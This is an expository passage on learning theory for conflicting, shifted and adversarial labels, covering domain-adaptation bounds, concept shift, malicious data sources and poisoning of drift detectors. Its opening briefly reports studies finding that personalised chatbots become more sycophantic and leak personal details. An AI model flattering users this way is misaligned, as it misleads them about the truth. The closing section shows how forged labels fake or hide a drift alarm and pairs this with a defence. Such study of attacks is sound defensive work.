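Even accurate personalisation can have bad effects. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) introduces a personalisation method and warns that it could make chatbots more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that chatbots were more often too quick to agree with users when they had a stored profile of them, although user context did not have this effect on GPT 5.1. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a chatbot may also bring sensitive personal information into answers where it doesn't belong.

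Sycophancy is a risk because a preference is not always a correct label. How formal an answer should be can depend on the user, but whether a medicine is safe at a given dose doesn't depend on what the user believes. A reward model trained only on a user's choices can't distinguish these cases if the user rewards agreement in both.

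## Can tasks with conflicting labels still help each other generalise?

A learner that knows which task each example comes from can keep conflicting rules apart, and may also be able to use one task's labels to learn another task's rule faster. The first task's labels can help even if every one of them is wrong for the second, but comparing the two tasks' inputs cannot guarantee that they will.

### The bound with the joint error

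The best-known guarantee for a model that learns from a source task and then works on a target task comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Pentina and Lampert (2016), in *Multi-Task Learning with Labeled and Unlabeled Tasks*, write it as

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + disc + λ

where S is the source and T the target. The discrepancy, disc, compares the two input distributions. Any two allowed models disagree on some share of the source inputs and some share of the target inputs, and disc is the largest gap between these shares for any pair of models. As before, λ is the lowest total error that a single allowed model can reach on the two tasks.

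The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that reaches λ.

1. If h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most that of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on target inputs.
2. That rate is at most disc higher than the rate at which they disagree on source inputs.
3. On source inputs, the models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most err_S(h) + err_S(h*).

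Adding these up gives the bound, since the two errors of h* sum to λ.

If the tasks share an input distribution, disc is zero and λ is the only term separating the two errors in the bound. The value of λ is at least δ, and it equals δ if the allowed models include either task's rule. If a model has learnt team A's rule perfectly, the bound on its error on team B's task is therefore 0 + 0.4, which equals its actual error.

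There is also a lower limit, because the errors on the two tasks sum to at least δ:

δ − err_S(h) ≤ err_T(h) ≤ δ + err_S(h)

A model with a 5% error on A's task therefore has an error between 35% and 45% on B's. Further training on A's labels brings the error on B's task closer to 40%, whether it started above or below that.

Many domain-adaptation methods reduce disc by training a network to compute features that have the same distribution in both tasks. When the inputs already have the same distribution, any features computed from them do too, so these methods have nothing to reduce. Poorly chosen features can still increase λ. Suppose a network gives types 1 and 10 the same features. Both teams flag type 1 and ignore type 10, but a model using these features must treat the two types alike, so it gets one of them wrong for both teams. This raises λ from 0.4 to 0.6.

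### Bounds that measure both kinds of shift

The joint error λ depends on both the allowed models and the tasks. If the models can only flag every message or none, λ is 1 for teams A and B, although they disagree on only 40% of messages. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues replaced λ with the average difference between the two labelling rules, which equals δ when the tasks have the same input distribution. But this difference is not well defined when some inputs occur in only one task, because the other task's data don't determine a label for them.

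Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, closed this gap by comparing labels on nearby inputs. They developed the result further in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). The comparison works as follows:

1. Match the source inputs to the target inputs so that the matched pairs are as close together as possible overall. This is called optimal transport.
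2. Measure the covariate shift, S_cov, from the distances between matched inputs.
3. Measure the concept shift, S_cpt, as the average distance between the label distributions of matched inputs.

The bound is then

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + L_h · L′ · S_cov + L · S_cpt

where err is the average loss. L_h limits how fast the model's output can change as the input changes. L′ and L limit how fast the loss can change with the output and with the label. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' bound, this one also covers noisy labels and numerical ones.

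Under pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution, so exact matching pairs each input with itself. S_cov is then 0, and S_cpt is δ for yes-or-no labels. With absolute loss, L is 1, so the new bound reduces to err_S(h) + δ, which the simple argument above already gives.

In practice, Chen and Xia make the matching unique by spreading each input's match over several neighbours, with a parameter β controlling the amount of spread. Since neighbouring inputs can have different labels, even two copies of the same task may then show some concept shift. They recommend a small positive β.

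Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate S_cov, but estimating S_cpt requires labels from both tasks. Anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate S_cpt could test the model on those data instead of relying on the bound for the "accurate pre-deployment error prediction" that the 2025 paper claims. The bound is more useful for finding out how much of the problem comes from the inputs and how much from the labels.

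Label noise inflates the estimate because the estimate compares individual labels instead of label probabilities. Suppose team A's clerk labels both datasets and mislabels one message in ten. Two labels for messages of the same type then differ with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the estimated concept shift is about 0.18 even though the rule is the same for both datasets. Chen and Xia prove an upper bound on this bias, but for the clerk's data the bound is 0.6, which is larger than the real disagreement between teams A and B.

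Chen and Xia's main experiment uses data from a public competition to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. The data contain about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families, and models that worked on some families did badly on others. In the 2025 version, they trained a small network on the largest family and tested it on the other 179. In the 2026 version, they trained on 60 families and tested on the other 120. The estimated bound followed the test error closely both times, and in 2026 they attributed the failures mainly to a large concept shift between families.

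The different families may still follow the same rules. The network received only 20 features of each enzyme, and the features left out could make P(Y|X) differ between families, as the missing customer records did for type 4 messages.

Chen and Xia also tested the bound on images at many points during training. On coloured digits, the bound followed the test error well. On PACS, which has photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object, it was much higher than the test error but moved in the same direction. Two methods that match features between tasks had lower bounds and lower errors on the coloured digits. This doesn't conflict with the argument against matching, which applies only when the inputs already have the same distribution.

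### Inferring the rule from the inputs

Some methods use unlabelled inputs to infer which rule a task is likely to follow. In marginal transfer learning, the model receives each input together with a summary of the unlabelled sample it came from, such as the sample's average features. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) credits this approach to Blanchard and colleagues (2011), who added such a summary to a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

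Suppose type 1 makes up 60% of the mail for clients with A's policy but only 10% for clients with B's. After training on many clients of both kinds, the model can apply A's rule whenever most of a client's sample is type 1. It can then classify a new client's mail without any labels from that client.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) states the underlying assumption that a task's input distribution contains information about the task. It also proves that, as the numbers of tasks and examples grow, the method's error approaches the lowest possible for a model that knows only the input and the input distribution. If all clients get the same mix of mail, the input distribution adds no information, and the lowest possible error is the same as for a pooled model.

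With few training clients, the model could do even worse. Small samples differ by chance, and a flexible model could memorise these differences and use them to identify each client. It would then fit the training data perfectly but fail on new clients.

*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) compares the method to in-context learning, where the context consists of labelled examples instead of unlabelled ones. Only labelled examples can distinguish team A from team R.

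Pentina and Lampert consider a learner that faces many tasks but can get labels for only some of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the discrepancy between every pair of tasks from unlabelled inputs.
2. Choose which tasks to label, and how much weight each task should give to the labels of each labelled task. Tasks with similar inputs get more weight, but a penalty discourages relying on only one or two tasks.
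3. Collect the labels.
4. Train a separate model for each task on the weighted labels.

They extend the 2010 bound to the average error over all tasks. Their algorithm minimises every part of the new bound that depends on its choices, except a weighted average of λ, which it cannot estimate from the available data. The algorithm therefore needs an assumption they call "task smoothness", which is that if two tasks have similar inputs, some allowed model does well on both.

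The assumption is plausible for product reviews. Mascara reviews and software reviews use "it doesn't run" in opposite senses, but they also differ in many other words, so the method would give them little weight in each other's training. Pentina and Lampert tested the method on reviews of 957 Amazon products, treating each product as a task. It did better than using one model for all unlabelled products. Collecting many labels for a few products also worked better than spreading the same number over all of them. When the method chose which half of the products to label, it did almost as well as separate models trained with labels for every product.

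Another experiment used 1,000 artificial tasks, each with inputs scattered around its own centre in a plane. A line through the origin and the task's centre separates the two labels, with the positive side on the left when looking from the origin towards the centre. Two tasks with centres on opposite sides of the origin therefore have exactly opposite rules. This causes little trouble when the centres are far apart, because the inputs differ. When the centres are near the origin, their inputs overlap almost completely, and smoothness fails. Only about 3% of the centres lie within one standard deviation of the origin, so the experiment mostly tests cases that suit the method.

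If all tasks have the same input distribution, the discrepancies are zero, apart from sampling error. Then only the penalty affects the weights, and it is lowest when all the labelled tasks are weighted equally for every task. The algorithm would therefore train every model on the same pool of conflicting labels. This includes the models for tasks that have their own labels, because the bound requires the learner to fix the weights before using any labels.

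### What opposite rules have in common

The earlier layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of features, z. The last layer turns these into a score, w · z + b, and the model flags the message if the score is positive. Changing the sign of w and b reverses every answer, so a network that has learnt A's rule has the features it needs for R's rule.

Whether tasks with conflicting labels help each other depends on what they share. Pentina and Lampert describe several approaches. One reuses training examples from other tasks, which fails for A and R because every label from one is wrong for the other. Another keeps the weights of different tasks' models close together, but this also fails because w and −w are as far apart as two weight vectors of the same length can be. A third shares the features but gives each task its own last layer, which works even for a full reversal.

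With separate last layers, opposite labels no longer have to cancel in training. Under cross-entropy, one example from team A changes the features according to the gradient

(p − y) · w

where p is the predicted probability of "flag" and y is the label. Suppose R's last layer has the opposite weights, −w and −b. For the same message, its prediction is 1 − p and its label is 1 − y, so the gradient is

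((1 − p) − (1 − y)) · (−w) = (p − y) · w

Both teams' examples therefore improve the shared features in exactly the same way. (If the two last layers start with the same weights, the gradients can cancel at first, but training then moves those layers apart.)

This requires knowing which team labelled each example. But if the learner knows A's rule and knows that a new client follows either that rule or its reversal, one clean label from the client is enough to tell which. Learning an arbitrary rule earlier took 51 random examples, so A's labels remove the need for nearly all of them, even if every one of A's labels is wrong for the client.

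Opposite labels are therefore very different from unrelated ones. Suppose team D wants types 1, 2, 6 and 7 flagged. It flags two of the five types that A flags and two of the five that A ignores, so A's label for a message carries no information about D's. The table shows how well a program could predict each client's label from A's label alone for the same message.

| Client's rule | Disagreement rate δ | Error if the program copies A's label | Error if it reverses A's label | Information in A's label |
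|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| B | 0.4 | 40% | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| D | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| R | 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The last column gives the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. Knowing A's label removes all uncertainty about R's but almost none about B's, although B agrees with A more often than R does. Because A flags exactly half its mail, its labels are uninformative only when δ is 0.5.

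Training on tasks with independent labels can still produce features that are useful for another task. Suppose one team wants messages about money flagged, another wants urgent messages flagged, and urgency is unrelated to the subject. A network trained for both teams learns features for recognising both properties. A third team that wants urgent messages about money flagged could reuse those features and would need labels only to train a new last layer.

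### Using old labels as a starting point

Usually the learner doesn't know how the new rule relates to the old one, but it could still assume A's rule until the client's own labels contradict it. Suppose the client follows B's policy, which is new to the learner, and provides six random labelled messages. On average, 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the mail will be of types the learner has no label for. Guessing on those types gives an expected error of 27%, while using A's rule reduces it to 0.4 × 53%, or 21%.

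So A's labels help here, despite the conflict. If the client followed R's policy instead, the same approach would be wrong on the whole 53%, which is worse than guessing. A better learner would detect that all six labels contradict A and try the reversal. Once the client has provided 51 labels, the choice hardly matters, because less than 1% of the mail is in types without a label.

Another option is to train on both sets of labels and choose how much weight to give each. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also proved a bound for this approach. It is always at least as tight as the corresponding bounds for using only target labels or weighting the two errors equally.

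*Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (Sloman, Caprio and Kaski, 2026) describes the same trade-off for a model that predicts health outcomes, which can learn from plentiful data from other places or scarce data from the place where people will use it. The paper's bound on avoidable error has separate terms for restrictions on the model, scarcity of data and distribution shift, so more data from dissimilar places can reduce the scarcity term while increasing the shift term.

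They also show that variation between tasks causes errors even without any of these problems. They measure error as the total variation distance between the learner's predicted distribution and the target task's. A learner that has perfectly learnt an equal pool of A's and B's labelled messages is still 0.2 from either team's distribution, and more data from the same pool cannot reduce this.

### When more training data raises the error

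Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. (This is a different group from the one that built CALD.) Each input is a list of P random numbers, x, and the training label is a weighted sum of them plus noise:

y = β · x + noise

Here β is the list of true weights, unrelated to Chen and Xia's parameter. At test time the input distribution is the same, but the true weights are β̃. The learner uses ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty's size is the one that works best for the old rule, β.

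Two numbers describe the change of rule when all the features have the same variance. The scaling factor κ is the length of β̃ divided by the length of β, and θ is the angle between them. With no training data, the learner predicts 0 for every input. With unlimited data, it learns β exactly. Its squared errors on the new task, not counting noise and in units of |β|², are then

no data: κ²

unlimited data: 1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²

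The second is smaller only if κ cos θ is greater than 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues show that the error moves steadily from the first value to the second as the data grow. More data therefore always help above this threshold, always hurt below it, and make no difference at exactly 1/2. They compare the threshold to a phase transition in physics. Noise in the training labels affects how quickly the error changes but not where the threshold is.

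The last column of the table, also calculated from the same model, gives the lowest error possible if the learner knows β exactly and can multiply all its weights by a single number, which may be negative.

| Change of rule | κ cos θ | Error with no data | Error with unlimited old data | Error after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights halved | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
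| Rotation by 60° | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rotation by 90° | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Full reversal | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Changing the sign of only some weights can be enough to cross the boundary. If the features are equally important and a share r of their weights change sign, κ cos θ is 1 − 2r, so adding more old data hurts once over a quarter of the weights have changed sign.

The threshold depends on how one measures error. After a 60° rotation, the old and new rules predict opposite signs for a third of inputs. If only the sign matters, the old rule is still right for the other two thirds, which is better than guessing. Under squared error, it is no better than always predicting 0, because squared error heavily penalises large predictions with the wrong sign.

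When features differ in variance, the error on the new task can fall and then rise as the learner trains on more old data. Ridge regression learns the effects of high-variance features from relatively few examples and needs more data for the others. If the rule changes only for the low-variance features, the error first falls as the learner picks up the effects that still hold, and can rise later as it learns the ones that don't. If the rule changes for the high-variance features instead, the error can rise first and then fall. There may therefore be a best amount of old data to use, but finding it requires labels from the new task.

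Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether the results hold for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained a small one on about a million linear rules with 32 features each. Each prompt contained examples of one rule and ended with a new input whose label the transformer had to predict. In the concept-shift tests, the examples followed the old rule but the correct answer followed a new one. The errors closely matched the theory. Longer prompts reduced the error when the shift was weak and increased it when the shift was strong.

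The transformer received no evidence of the new rule, unlike the language models whose prompts demonstrated a reversal, so this is not a failure to learn from the prompt.

When features differed in variance, the result also depended on the transformer's training data. A transformer trained on data with the same mix of variances closely matched a version of ridge regression that adjusts its penalty to each feature. A transformer trained only on equal-variance features had larger errors than the theory predicted for ordinary ridge regression.

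The researchers found a similar pattern with logistic regression on images of digits and clothes. They split each image into components and shuffled the less prominent ones between test images, so those components no longer indicated the label. When few informative components remained, training on more images lowered accuracy. Shuffling also created combinations of components that were not in the original images, so this was not a pure concept shift.

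Old data do harm in the solvable model because the learner applies the old weights unchanged. After a full reversal, unlimited old data raise its error from 1 to 4, but multiplying the learnt weights by −1 reduces the error to 0. The best multiplier is κ cos θ, and the learner can estimate this single number from far fewer new labels than it would need to learn all P weights. The old weights are useless to this learner only at 90°, because the best multiplier there is 0.

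## What can be learned when some labels are adversarial or unreliable?

An adversary chooses labels to make the learner fail, and may know the learner's algorithm. Team B's labels also contradict team A's, but team B is honestly following a different policy. More examples will correct for a careless clerk's random mistakes, but more examples from an attacker only add to the damage.

An attacker gains little by openly reversing every label, because the learner can reverse them back. The attack works only while the learner cannot identify which labels are reversed.

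### Why half is the limit

Suppose ten offices of one company send labelled messages. All ten should follow the same policy, but an attacker controls some of them and reverses their labels. If the attacker controls three offices, the other seven agree with each other. If we know the attacker controls fewer than half of the offices, the learner can use the majority's labels.

If the attacker may control five of the ten offices, there is no majority to follow. Suppose offices 1 to 5 send labels that fit A's rule and offices 6 to 10 send labels that fit R's. Either the policy is A's and the attacker controls the second group, or the policy is R's and the attacker controls the first. The learner receives the same file in both cases. Any model's errors in the two cases add up to 1, so no algorithm can guarantee an error below 1/2. More messages would not break the tie, nor would more offices if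 the attacker could still control half of them. An attacker with over half of the offices can create the same tie by leaving some of its labels correct.

In *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, Qiao and Valiant (2017) say this symmetry makes estimation impossible once half the sources are malicious. They mention two ways around this limit, both of which *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) develops.

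The first is list-decodable learning, in which the learner may return a short list of answers. Suppose every office labels all ten types and at least a fifth of the offices are honest. Then at least a fifth of the offices follow the true policy. At most five policies can each have that large a share, so a list of five is always long enough.

The second is semi-verified learning, in which the learner also receives a few trusted labels. One trusted label is enough to choose between A and R. For a list of five policies, if the true policy differs from each of the others on at least 40% of messages, the earlier formula for recognising a task gives 12 random trusted labels for a 95% chance of success. Learning the policy from trusted labels alone took 51, so the untrusted labels reduce the number of trusted labels needed, even if four-fifths of the offices are dishonest.

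An estimate chosen from a list can't be more accurate than the best one on it. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the semi-verified learners that relied on them also had large errors.

### When fewer than half the sources are corrupt

Real offices send finite samples, so data from two honest offices rarely match exactly, and an attacker can pass off false data as normal variation. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) worked out how much damage this allows. In their setting, N sources each supply m labelled examples of the same task. An attacker who knows all the data and the learning algorithm then replaces the data from a share α of the sources with any data at all.

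They prove that if α is below 1/2, the learner's error approaches that of the best allowed model as m grows. Their learner works in two steps:

1. For every pair of sources, find the largest difference between any allowed model's error rates on the two datasets. This is their discrepancy. Keep a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold.
2. Train as usual on all the data from the sources that remain.

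The discrepancy in the previous section compared only inputs, but this one also uses labels. It is about 1 between an honest office and one that reverses every label, because A's rule has an error of 0 on the honest office's data and 1 on the other's. Between an office that follows A and one that follows B, it is about 0.4, the rate at which the two rules disagree.

Honest datasets become more alike as m grows, so the threshold can shrink while all the honest sources still pass. A corrupt source can also pass, but only if it is close to at least half of the others. At least one of those must be honest, which limits the harm the corrupt source can do.

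If the attacker has to pick its sources before seeing the data, the learner's excess error (its error minus that of the best allowed model) is at most of the order of

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is what the honest data would achieve on their own, and the second is the cost of the attack. With 100 sources of 400 examples each, 20 of them corrupt, the terms are 0.006 and 0.010. For one honest source working alone, the corresponding figure is 0.05. An honest office can therefore gain from sharing data even if a fifth of the participants are malicious. The learner doesn't need to know α, but the result ignores computing time, and comparing datasets across all allowed models can be slow.

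The learner needs to know which examples came from the same source. If it merges all the data before training, the attacker can make its error exceed α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1/20 on some tasks, however much data there is. For α = 0.2, this threshold is about 3%. Konstantinov and colleagues compare this with a classic result for single datasets: if an attacker can change each example with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1 − α), or 25% for α = 0.2.

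Adding more sources doesn't eliminate the error caused by the attack either. For any learner and any number of sources, there are tasks on which the error can exceed α/(8m). For example, suppose one message in 2,000 is of an eleventh type. With 400 messages per office, about 15 of the 80 honest offices have an example of it. The attacker can put one example with the opposite label into 15 of its own 20 offices, which leaves the learner with a tie. With a thousand times as many offices, both counts grow a thousandfold and the tie remains. But with 40,000 messages per office, nearly every honest office has examples, and 80 offices outvote 20.

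The theorem assumes that all honest sources follow the same rule. Suppose 45 offices honestly follow team A's rule, 35 honestly follow team B's, and an attacker controls the other 20. If the attacker's offices copy B's rule, 55 offices agree, so the learner keeps those and discards all of A's. The attacker has then decided which team's rule the model learns, using only labels that are correct under B's rule.

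### Estimating probabilities from untrusted batches

Qiao and Valiant studied the related problem of estimating a probability distribution. Ten message types and two labels make 20 combinations, and a good estimate of each one's frequency would reveal the labelling rule. Each source sends a batch of m examples. Honest batches come from distributions within distance η of the true one, while a fraction α of the batches may contain anything.

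If a fraction α of the batches is malicious, each batch has m examples, and honest sources differ by η, the algorithm reaches an error of the order of η + α/√m for small α (below 1/900 in the theorem). No algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η + α/√(2m) more than half the time, even with unlimited batches. If honest sources agree exactly and a tenth of the batches are malicious, this limit is 0.07 for single examples and 0.007 for batches of 100. If honest sources differ by η = 0.05, the limit stays above 0.1 however large the batches are.

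Batches help for the same reason that episodes helped to separate mixed tasks. Suppose the attacker wants the learner to overestimate a label's frequency by a small amount, d. In a batch of m examples, the label's expected count must rise by m · d, while its normal variation grows only in proportion to √m. The distribution of whole batches therefore changes by roughly d · √m. An attacker who controls a share α of the batches can hide a change of about α, so d can be at most about α/√m.

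The algorithm is impractical for large problems because it estimates the probability of every set of combinations, and 20 combinations already form about a million sets. *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019) notes that the original work left open whether an efficient algorithm exists. According to *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020), a later estimator needs at least about n/α² batches for n combinations, ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 20 and α = 0.1, that is about 2,000 batches.

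### Unreliable sources without an attacker

Sources can also mislead a learner without anyone intending it. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) assumes that all sources have the same best classifier but differ in their inputs and in how noisy their labels are. A learner that knows the sources' ranking by relevance to the target task can reach a very low error, but without that ranking, no learner can guarantee an error of a lower order than the target task's own data would allow.

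The proof uses only two inputs. All sources give the first the same label. The second has a correct label, for example "flag", that the learner must find.

- A benign source contains only the second input, always with the correct label.
- A noisy source contains the second input less often, and labels it correctly only slightly more than half the time.

Occasionally, a noisy source happens to produce m examples of the second input that all have the same label. Its data then look exactly like a benign source's, but in nearly half of these cases every label is wrong.

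Suppose each example from a noisy source is the second input half the time, and its label is almost random. With m = 5, the probability that all five examples are of the second input and have the wrong label is about (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. Among 51,200 noisy sources, about 50 will have the wrong label on all five, and about 50 will have the second input with the right label on all five. The difference between these counts has a standard deviation of about 10, so even if ten benign sources support the right label, the wrong one will be ahead about one time in six. With m = 10, it would take about 52 million noisy sources for the wrong label to be ahead that often.

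Counting every label doesn't solve the problem, because the benign sources' 50 correct labels make no visible difference among 128,000 nearly random ones. In the proof, the noisy sources' preference for the correct label is also too weak to detect reliably, even when all their data is combined.

The number of sources must therefore grow exponentially with the number of examples per source. The theorem's condition is much stricter than this example suggests. With no limit on label noise, each extra example per source multiplies the required number of noisy sources by 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

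A learner with a ranking of the datasets by relevance could start with the benign ones. Hanneke and Kpotufe's general procedure adds the datasets in order of relevance and, after each addition, discards the models that do significantly worse than the best one on the data so far. The learner can use any model that remains at the end. An approximate ranking can be enough, because mistakes in the order matter mainly around the point where adding more datasets stops helping.

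The difficulty also depends on the kind of noise, which they describe with a number β between 0 and 1:

P(h disagrees with the best model) ≤ C · (excess error of h)^β

where C is a constant. At β = 1, which includes error-free labels, simply pooling all the data is nearly optimal. The impossibility result applies when β is below 1, but only if m < 2/β − 1. For β = 0.5, that means at most two examples per source, so it remained possible that larger datasets would solve the problem.

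Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, show that they don't. In their construction, even the better sources are noisy. These contain the second input somewhat more often than the others and label it somewhat more reliably. For any m, a large enough number of sources makes it impossible to identify the better ones well enough to match a learner that knows which they are. The condition is

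N ≥ m^(mβ/(1 − β))

For β = 0.5, this is mᵐ, or 3,125 sources with five examples each and ten billion sources with ten examples each.

Few real collections of data come close to this. The loss can also be small in absolute terms. With β = 0.5 and ten billion sources of ten examples each, the uninformed learner's excess error is on the order of 0.0001. An informed learner could reduce it almost to zero, but users would hardly notice the difference. The theorem rules out a universal method for combining datasets, but we can infer little from it about how well existing methods work on a few hundred sources.

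Hanneke and Xu also describe a case in which a learner can find the good source without help. One source labels the second input correctly, say, 60% of the time, and all the others label it by fair coin toss. For each source, their algorithm discards the models that do significantly worse on its data than the best model does, then returns any model that remains. Randomly labeled data rarely eliminate any models, so the good source's data usually determine which ones remain. Pooling fails here if the number of sources grows at least in proportion to m, because the noise from the random labels outweighs the signal from the good source.

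The filter that Konstantinov and colleagues propose would instead discard the good source, given enough examples per source, because that source differs from the majority. But Hanneke and Xu's algorithm has no protection against an attacker, since a single source with reversed labels can eliminate the correct model. Choosing between the two methods requires knowing whether to expect useless sources or malicious ones. This can't be determined from the labels, because if one source leans towards "flag" and many others label at random, that source could be the only informative one or the only dishonest one.

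### When the attacker chooses each label in turn

An attacker can do more damage if it chooses each label after seeing the program's prediction. If the program is deterministic, the attacker can make every prediction wrong by declaring the opposite answer correct.

No algorithm can ensure few mistakes here, so guarantees limit the learner's regret, its total loss minus that of the best comparison rule in hindsight. If the comparison rules are A's and R's, one of them must be right in at least 500 of the 1,000 rounds. In each round, the learner can choose one of the two rules at random, favoring the one that has made fewer mistakes so far. With suitable odds, its expected number of mistakes is at most 19 more than the better rule's, provided the attacker can't foresee the random choices.

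A single fixed rule is a weak standard if the correct rule changes several times. The best sequence of rules with a limited number of switches is a stronger one. The bound is simplest under log loss, the cross-entropy from earlier, which is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms.

Take two rules, 1,000 rounds and four switches:

1. There are two choices for the first rule and C(999, 4) ways to place four switches in the 999 gaps between rounds. This makes 2 · C(999, 4) sequences, or about 82.5 billion.
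2. The learner treats all of them as equally likely at the start, updates their odds by Bayes' rule after each label, and predicts with the weighted average.
3. Over all 1,000 rounds, this average gives the actual labels at least 1/82.5 billion of the probability that the best sequence gives them. The learner's total loss is therefore at most ln(2 · C(999, 4)), or about 25 nats, higher than the best sequence's.

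Suppose A's rule and R's rule each apply in half the rounds, a tenth of the labels are mistakes, and each rule assigns a probability of 0.9 to its own answer.

| Predictions | Total log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Best sequence with four switches | 325 |
| The learner | at most 350 |
| 50:50 in every round | 693 |
| A's rule throughout | 1,204 |

The bound of 25 nats holds for any sequence of labels, including one that an attacker designs. The learner doesn't have to store billions of sequences, because a method called fixed share keeps only one weight per rule. It updates the weights after each label, then moves a small share of each rule's weight to the other rule. If that share is 4/999, the extra loss is at most about 27 nats.

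Frequent switches make the guarantee useless. With 500 switches, the bound on the extra loss is about 690 nats, nearly the total loss from predicting 50:50 every time. The bound is also of little use if the labels fit neither rule, because even the best sequence of rules then predicts badly.

### Faking or hiding a rule change

An attacker who controls only some of the labels can still target the detectors that companies use to decide when to retrain. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes such attacks from ordinary noise because a malicious party is working against the system. Injecting a false concept while the real one is stable raises a false alarm. During a real change, forged data can significantly slow adaptation, even if far fewer examples follow the false concept than the new one. According to the paper, corrupting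 individual examples can hinder or exaggerate adaptation, while injecting a whole false concept can misdirect adaptation or cancel it completely.

An attacker can fool the Drift Detection Method (DDM), described earlier, with only a few forged labels. After 1,000 checked messages with 100 mistakes, 21 forged labels in a row, all contradicting the program, are enough for DDM to declare a drift. DDM starts storing examples for the new model when it issues a warning, at the 11th forged label, so all the stored examples are forged. The company then replaces a working program with one trained only on the attacker's labels.

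Hiding a real change takes more forged labels. Suppose the client's policy reverses, so the program is wrong on 90% of genuine checks. To keep the overall error rate at 10%, the attacker has to add, for every genuine label, eight forged ones that agree with the program. With four forged labels per genuine one, DDM still raises an alarm, but only after about 65 genuine labels instead of 24.

Trusted labels protect against both attacks. After an alarm, the company's own staff can label a few random messages before anyone retrains the program. If the staff mislabel one message in ten and the choice is between the old rule and its reversal, two labels that both fit the old rule multiply the odds in its favour by 81. A hidden change doesn't set off an alarm, so the staff have to keep labelling random messages all the time. If DDM uses only their labels, the attacker can't influence it.
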